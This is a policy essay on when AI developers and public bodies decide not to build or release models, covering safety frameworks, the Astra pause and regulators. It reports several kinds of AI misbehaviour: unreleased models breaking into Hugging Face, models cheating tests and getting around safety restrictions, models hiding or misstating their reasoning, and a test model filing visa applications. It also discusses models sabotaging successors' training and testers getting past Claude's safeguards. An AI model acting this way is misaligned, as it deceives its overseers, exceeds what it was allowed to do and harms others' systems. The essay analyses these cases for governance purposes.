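A British clinic must persuade an authority outside its own field to license it to create an embryo, whereas a company generally needs no licence to train an AI model. Most decisions not to build or release an AI system therefore happen inside the organisation that would build it, and few become public.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) gathered evidence on ordinary AI projects. They distinguish non-development, a decision not to build a system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. They reviewed about 160 academic papers, industry reports and other publications, identified six kinds of reason for either decision, and then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

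The first set came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 recorded a response such as a suspension or withdrawal, and 91 of those involved an AI system that someone had actually abandoned. The second set came from a survey of people who work on AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued but that respondents thought should have ended.

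| Reason for giving up the system | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff and others | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 23–26 | 11 |
| The organisation's own priorities | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 6 |

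A case can have several reasons, and the ranges show where the study gives two different counts.

Organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems in the database, whereas only one of the 12 surveyed projects ended at the deployment stage. So the systems that organisations gave up after deployment had mostly caused harm, drawn protest or run into legal trouble, while those they gave up earlier did not work, cost too much or no longer suited them.

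Part of this contrast comes from where the researchers looked. A database of controversies will contain many ethical complaints, and 12 projects described by volunteers are too few to support percentages. But the survey adds cases that never reached the news. Its most useful finding, which does not depend on the counts, is that most respondents said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to build. One respondent had warned that a system for reading leases might invent details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

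Without such a process, teams can discover basic problems late. Four of the surveyed teams had trouble finding reliably correct answers to check their system against. One, which wanted to identify vessels with high-risk labour practices, stopped while still defining the problem. Two others gave up only once they were training or testing a model.

Many of the refusals were also temporary. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several survey respondents expected their organisation to return to an abandoned project when it had more time or staff.

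The most common reason in the survey, that a system does not work well enough, is little help in deciding whether to stop work on a frontier model. Frontier developers worry about models that are too good at some tasks, such as breaking into other people's computers. A developer would not stop work on such a model for poor performance, so it needs a separate rule for when to stop.

### What makes a frontier developer stop

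The largest developers have written such rules for themselves, in voluntary policies called safety frameworks. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. The table shows when a halt applies under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

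| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model able to automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | A model that reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability without adequate safeguards |
| What has to wait | Development and release | Release at High, and development as well at Critical |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
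| Effect of a careless rival | Anthropic's commitment to delay may not apply | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

Anthropic has committed to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own protections are as good.

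Neither scenario covers having a close rival that takes few precautions, which is when a company feels the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic argues that if it stopped in that case, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That could well be true of one company acting alone, but each company could say the same about the others. Neither commitment takes effect without evidence about rivals, which is hard to get because a developer usually knows little about their unreleased models. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice open.

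OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This condition is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a rival has released such a system, but it still allows OpenAI to loosen its rules in response to the least careful developer.

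Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's. Its September 2025 revision calls for a reviewed safety argument before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. The revision extended this provision to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy was firmer, with a promise to pause that did not depend on what anyone else did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause, tied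 to safeguards that would keep risk at an acceptable level.

Anthropic first loosened the details of its safety policy. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was well short of each danger threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Then, on 24 February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and removed the unconditional commitment to pause.

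Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, developers also have more powerful models. The second reason was that governments had done little about AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had called the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition"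 in a statement to Business Insider.

The third reason is the strongest, because a promise that nobody can keep will eventually be abandoned. But a company that cannot make a model safe enough by its own earlier standard can also decline to build it, which was the purpose of the promise to pause. The first reason supports a weaker rule only if uncertainty counts in favour of going ahead, and under British embryo law it counts against. Anthropic had itself taken the cautious course in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards without being sure that its models required them.

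Critics objected to the loss of a fixed barrier. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. This fairly corrects anyone who thought the old promise was binding, but it also means that the new commitments are no more secure than the old one.

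In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, though it did not commit to doing so. In July, however, it decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools made research far faster but other factors slowed progress by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration. That aim is reasonable, but the company could now hand much of its research to AI without triggering any commitment to delay.

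OpenAI's policy drew a similar complaint. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's attention to risks from models used inside the company, but said the text was not "much of a commitment", because it stated no level of assurance for the safeguards. OpenAI then had to apply the framework to one of its models.

### Astra and the pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Soon afterwards, OpenAI was testing Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected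 systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI went further on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while staff ran smaller experiments and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company also extended its automatic monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm and are expected to stop the activity if they cannot. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

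This halt is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop training, at considerable cost, when its own rules require it or when it becomes alarmed. The halt also covered more than the one model that had come close to a threshold. But it began after models had attacked another company, and OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

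Astra is an example of Collingridge's dilemma inside a company. OpenAI learned what the model could do by testing it, after it had already built the capability. A threshold that depends on such tests can delay a release or the next stage of training, but a company that wanted to decide against creating the capability would have to do so earlier, based on a forecast.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. In mid-November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause had worked as a stage gate, which the model's successor passed. OpenAI's posts of August 2026 explain how to continue safely and do not consider giving Astra up. In the first of them, OpenAI looks forward to models like Astra being "deployed responsibly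 and broadly".

The episode changed OpenAI's view of its rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Stopping would then be the default for every such run, which was not the case under any earlier version of either company's policy. OpenAI called the fullest form of these documents, modelled on those for aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration it was still working towards.

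### Models that stay inside the company

By November the argument had moved from particular models to whether companies should release their best ones at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

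The sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and as models improve they get better at passing by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

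Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But in their replies, the companies did not dispute that the problem was serious. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

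One proposal in this debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use and not release them to the public. Criminals cannot misuse a model without access to it, and the company can still decide to release it later. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face that year supports this, because the models that carried it out were unreleased.

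Anthropic's policy describes dangers that remain even if a company keeps a model from customers. Staff may rely on the model to write code and do research, and may give it access to valuable systems. If the model had harmful aims, it could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Thieves might also copy the model.

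Internal use can also speed up development. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If such a model also helps with AI research, a company that withholds it from the public may still use it to build the next one sooner. An AI company can gain a great deal from a model it never sells, while the council in the earlier example gets nothing from its finished camera software as long as it stays switched off.

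The employees who wanted training to stop were proposing non-development, but those who wanted to keep the results inside the company were not. Outsiders might not notice the difference, because the company announces no new model in either case.

### A company's own safety staff

Company staff can raise the option of stopping, as the Axios report shows. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and shares its full risk reports with at least 200 of them. These channels are more useful to an employee who thinks the company has broken its rules than to one who thinks it has followed them but should still not build the model.

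Anthropic's risk reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but the policy does not ordinarily require a separate study of what would happen if Anthropic did not build the next model. It comes closest when the company justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already pose, because the report must then set out the benefits, "if any", of advancing frontier capabilities. To analyze refusal as carefully as the German commission analyzed a future without reactors, Anthropic would have to do so for every major decision to train, including those it does not justify by comparison with rivals.

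AI companies meet the third condition, authority, better than any parliamentary office. Their leaders can halt a training run the same day, but they are also responsible for revenue. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk reports, and the company's shares now trade on the stock market. Neither company's framework gives the decision to people without a stake in the business, whereas British law largely does so for embryo research.

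This conflict of interest doesn't always favour going ahead. OpenAI lost weeks of training because of the attack on Hugging Face, so a company has commercial reasons to prevent accidents that people will trace back to it. An independent opinion matters most where the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, or would come years later and be hard to attribute, because the company has less incentive to prevent it.

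Anthropic has taken a step towards a governance body that can seriously consider not building a capability. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. When the argument for going ahead rests largely on comparison with rivals, both the trust and the board must approve it. But a full outside review is required only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days after receiving the report to comment, and the company may already have acted by then. The outside auditors whom six companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord will have the same problem if they see decisions only after the companies have made them.

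The evidence on whether such bodies survive is mixed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, shortly before the Astra pause. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if OpenAI did disband the team, nothing in the dispute shows that it did so to punish the team for advising against a model. But outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's reasons, whereas anyone could read the debates where members of Congress explained why they wanted to close the OTA.

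A company's rules also have to last, and they are less secure than those of the public bodies. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause after less than two and a half years, before its models reached the higher levels at which it expected safeguards to be hardest to provide. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can change the policy again only with the approval of the board, which must consult the trust. They must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

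## What public AI bodies may refuse today

When an AI company breaks or rewrites its own safety rules, a public body could in principle still stop it. Since 2023, Britain, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations have each set up a body to examine advanced AI. The British and American bodies test models, and the UN body summarises research. The EU body can start a process that ends with an order to take a model off the market, but it cannot stop a company from developing the model.

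### Testing by agreement in Britain

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers created it inside the science ministry without an Act of Parliament, so it has no legal powers of its own. Its founding paper tasked it with testing advanced AI systems, researching safety, and sharing what it learns with governments, companies and the public. The paper stated that the institute is not a regulator.

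A developer that wants the institute's opinion lets the institute's staff test a model before release. The staff look for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and for ways around the model's safeguards. They give the results to the developer, which decides what to do. In autumn 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team got past the safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. The model had been on sale for four weeks by the time the two institutes published this finding. Anthropic alone made the decision to go ahead, and it may have had good reason, since other companies' models had the same weakness.

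The institute can advise a company to wait but cannot force it to. Its founding paper does not stop it from studying what would happen if nobody built a capability. But its expertise is in testing models that already exist, and by then it is too late to decide not to build the capability, as OpenAI's experience with Astra showed.

### The American centre and the order of June 2026

The United States founded a similar institute in the Commerce Department, also in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

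The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sets out how the federal government may examine a frontier model. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is developing has reached that level. If it has, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

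Every step after the first requires the developer's agreement. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds the model too dangerous. The threshold is therefore not a stage gate like the one for the SPICE balloon, and the developer has no duty to stop when a model reaches it.

Before the order, some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, referring to the agency that decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. But the order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but no agency can use the order to require licences.

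The waiting period shrank too, to 30 days. A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days may be enough to test whether a model can break into well-protected computers. It is too short to study whether the country would be better off without the model, for the same reason that two weeks, the deadline in the bill to revive the OTA, would be too short.

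The White House finished the detailed testing framework in August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether the framework lets testers advise against releasing a model.

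CAISSI is in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, though the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Even without giving an order, a White House that wants AI to advance quickly could discourage staff from proposing refusal.

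### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" (*Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

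The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines in the first two columns below. The third column gives an assessment of whether each step could lead to a refusal.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could it end in a refusal? |
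|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if managers follow the team's advice |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company acts on the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Yes, if the company writes a rule to stop when a model fails them |
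| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | Yes, if the board uses powers it already has |

No step in the accord lets anyone outside a company stop a model. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the accord sets no date for finishing the audits. A company could therefore hire auditors on time, release a model in January and receive a critical audit in June.

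In finance, a bad audit matters because lenders, investors and stock exchanges react to it. An AI audit would need similar backing, for example from a law or from large customers that refuse to buy a model without a clean report. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, also asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors could bring it business, but the question is fair when each company hires its own auditor.

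The accord might still become a step towards refusal. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Companies that already have auditors and written standards could comply with such a law more easily, and officials could use those standards as examples.

So far, the task force has focused more on incident reporting than on stopping models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027,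 to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last subject leaves room for the advisers to ask whether companies should build models they cannot control. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the advisers would be raising an option that nobody was yet preparing to adopt.

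### What New York and California left out

New York's legislature nearly gave the state the power to refuse a deployment. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops this ban. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

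The ban would have been weaker than a licensing requirement, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and the state could only have sued if it disagreed. But it would have set a limit that a company could not change. Under the final act, a company can announce that a model is dangerous, explain how it manages the danger and release it.

California also considered a prohibition before settling on disclosure. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from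 using models internally, which no public body would otherwise be sure to see.

SB 53 has one provision that could make a refusal enforceable. A developer's framework must explain how the developer uses risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company's promise in its framework to stop at a certain threshold therefore has some legal force in California. But the company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small compared with what a frontier model can earn.

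In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If a similar law overrode those of New York and California, it would remove the main legal duties on frontier developers in the United States without necessarily creating a federal power to refuse.

### What the European Union can forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, forbids certain practices, whoever is responsible for them. Other articles let the European Commission act against a particular general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot. The Commission's AI Office does most of the regulatory work on these models.

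Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally listed eight forbidden practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes from a personality profile alone, and building databases of faces by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live cameras to identify people in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a kidnapped child. The penalty for a forbidden practice can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

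In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026. The agreement followed an outcry over images people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Lawmakers acted only once the harm was visible, much as Collingridge would have predicted. The same agreement postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

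These bans cover sale and use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a company may build a forbidden system as long as nobody in the EU puts it into service. Like the Swiss ban on modified crops, the European bans prevent deployment, but they have no end date.

The powers over general-purpose models are more relevant to frontier developers. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

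The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to dangers. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these orders "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

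The power is only four months old, so there is little record to judge it by. An earlier case under a different law suggests what an order might achieve. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and asking users to confirm their age. The order worked as a short moratorium with conditions, which changed how OpenAI offered the product in Italy but did not lead the company to give up the model.

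The recall power has two large gaps. It applies only after a developer has placed a model on the European market, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded its files, making recall impossible. The Act also generally does not count a model as on the market if its developer uses it only for internal work that is not essential to the developer's products and does not affect people's rights. The power therefore does not cover some of the unreleased models that worried employees at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026.

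A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills these gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise covers development, which the recall power does not. But each company defines what it considers acceptable, so the AI Office can more easily check whether a company followed its own criteria than whether it should have built the model.

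### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The founding resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may not tell governments what to do.

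This rule resembles the OTA's practice of giving options without recommendations, and it need not stop the panel from considering refusal. The panel could report that a moratorium on a certain capability would reduce one risk, increase another and cost a certain amount, and leave the choice to governments. The greater obstacle is that the panel summarises existing research. If few researchers have studied what would happen without a capability, the panel will have little to report, however open its members are to the idea.

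No government has to act on the panel's findings. The panel presents its report to the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can discuss a halt but cannot impose one. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

### Whether not building is among the options

A body is unlikely to study refusal if the people who direct it assume that AI will advance whatever they do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for such assumptions in three texts from opposing camps: a warning about superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms to marginalised groups. The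 paper compares the texts' visions of the future, their values, and their views of science and of how much people can influence events.

One comparison of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR concluded that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global halt, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments stay out of the way, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless affected communities gain power. Only DAIR made refusal central, treating a decision not to build as a legitimate choice for any harmful system.

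This last finding needs qualifying, because MIRI also wants countries to be able to choose non-development, by stopping the development of superintelligence. MIRI would refuse one capability because it might kill everyone, while DAIR would let communities refuse ordinary systems they do not want. A public body could consider either kind of refusal, but it would need quite different evidence for each.

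Oldenburg and Papyshev then briefly considered policy in the EU and five countries, including Britain, the United States and China. In their view, Britain's institute "accepts the inevitability of increasingly powerful models". They say Brazil's government treats AI as a condition of progress and Russia's treats it as a strategic asset. They report no government that treats not developing AI as an ordinary option. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable.

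The evidence about governments is limited. Three manifestos cannot show what officials believe, and the study did not trace how the manifestos' ideas might have reached them. The study's short account of the EU covers the Act's risk categories but omits Article 5, which shows that lawmakers can refuse particular uses. Most likely, governments do consider refusing narrow applications but seldom consider refusing more capable general-purpose models.

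The study's remedy could make this worse. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to rely less on predictions and more on pilot projects and the observed effects of AI, with better compensation for people it harms. That suits problems that appear gradually and can be corrected. But a body that waits for observed effects can only refuse something that already exists, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. They answer that regulators can take precautions too, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which learns from accidents. Yet that commission also licenses reactors before they operate, so it learns from accidents in a field where operating is prohibited by default, and frontier AI has no such prohibition.

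Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives a more direct way to put refusal on the agenda. It argues that some AI applications are not worth pursuing and that states should assess them before development begins, perhaps through an independent body. The assessors would ask:

- whether the expected benefit is realistic without a technical breakthrough;
- what could go wrong, including through the data the system needs;
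- whether the developer is competent to build it safely and fairly;
- whether the developer and user can monitor it and answer for its effects;
- whether its ethical problems have known solutions;
- whether something other than AI could do the job with less risk.

The last of these raises the option of not building. A council considering camera software to find missing children, for instance, would have to compare it with hiring more people to search. Chatham House proposes the assessment for systems that a government wants to use or support with grants, so the government could refuse by not paying, as Congress did with the supersonic airliner. The method works less well for a privately funded frontier model, which has so many possible uses, numbering in the thousands, that assessors cannot easily say what it is for or what could replace it.

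### The case for bodies that only test and advise

Supporters of the American and British approach can argue that it gives governments better access to unfinished models, since a developer has less reason to hide a model from testers who cannot ban it. Governments can then learn about a danger before the public does. The order of June 2026 also offers companies confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Their approval shows that the arrangement suits them, and voluntary testing depends on their cooperation.

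But a power to refuse can also give a body access. British clinics give the HFEA information about embryo treatment because they cannot work without a licence, and the AI Office can fine a developer that denies it access to a model. The argument is therefore strongest in countries where no law makes developers cooperate. Even there, the developer decides which model to show, when and for how long.

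Engineers may also speak more frankly to a technical partner they trust than to a regulator who could use their doubts against them. But outsiders have to trust both the engineers and the technical partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". That criticism applies especially to an unpublished framework and a centre that no longer publishes its research.

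The best argument for advisory bodies may be that they can act quickly. A testing team can write a new test within weeks of discovering a new danger. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that waited for full legal power before examining any models would have examined none in those five years. However, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. If tests can no longer reliably show what a model will do, a body that can only test is of little use, while one with the power to refuse could still tell the developer to wait.

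These are good reasons to have bodies that test without regulating, but weaker reasons to leave the power to refuse with the developer, because one institution can test a model while another decides whether it may go ahead. Britain divided the work this way for mitochondrial donation.

### How the bodies score

The table applies the four conditions for serious consideration to each body as it stood in early December 2026.

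| Body | Can it raise refusal? | Does it analyse refusal as carefully as other options? | Can anyone adopt the refusal? | Would it survive raising it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, though its main work is testing existing models | No, testing does not compare building with not building | Only the developer, unless Parliament passes a law | Untested; ministers could close it |
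| US centre (CAISSI) | Doubtful, given its informal reporting to the White House | No, its testing is voluntary and its research unpublished | Only the developer, unless Congress passes a law | Untested; already weak |
| EU AI Office | Yes for release, hardly for development | Partly, it can evaluate a model's risks in depth | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Untested; the Act gives it some protection |
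| UN scientific panel | Yes, as a finding but not as advice | Only where research already exists | Only national governments | Untested; needs continued support from member states |

The AI Office scores highest because its findings can lead to a binding decision. It falls well short of the German nuclear commission on the second condition, because its evaluations cover a model's risks and compliance and do not have to describe a future without the model. An official does not have to ask whether Europe needs a model before concluding that it is too dangerous to sell.

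None of the four appears to have publicly advised against building a frontier model, so the last column is based on how secure each body is in law. The AI Office has duties under the EU's AI Act, and removing them would require the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. They have already postponed other parts of the Act under pressure to help industry. The American centre has much less protection. Within a year and a half, the administration renamed it twice and brought it closer to the White House, without needing a vote in Congress.

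## Proposals for an AI body with power to stop development

The European Commission can order a company to take an AI model off the market, but no public body in Europe or the United States can order a company not to train one. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a department with that power in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September.

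### What the bill would ban and what it would pause

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which generally means AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, defines it in two ways. A system counts if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

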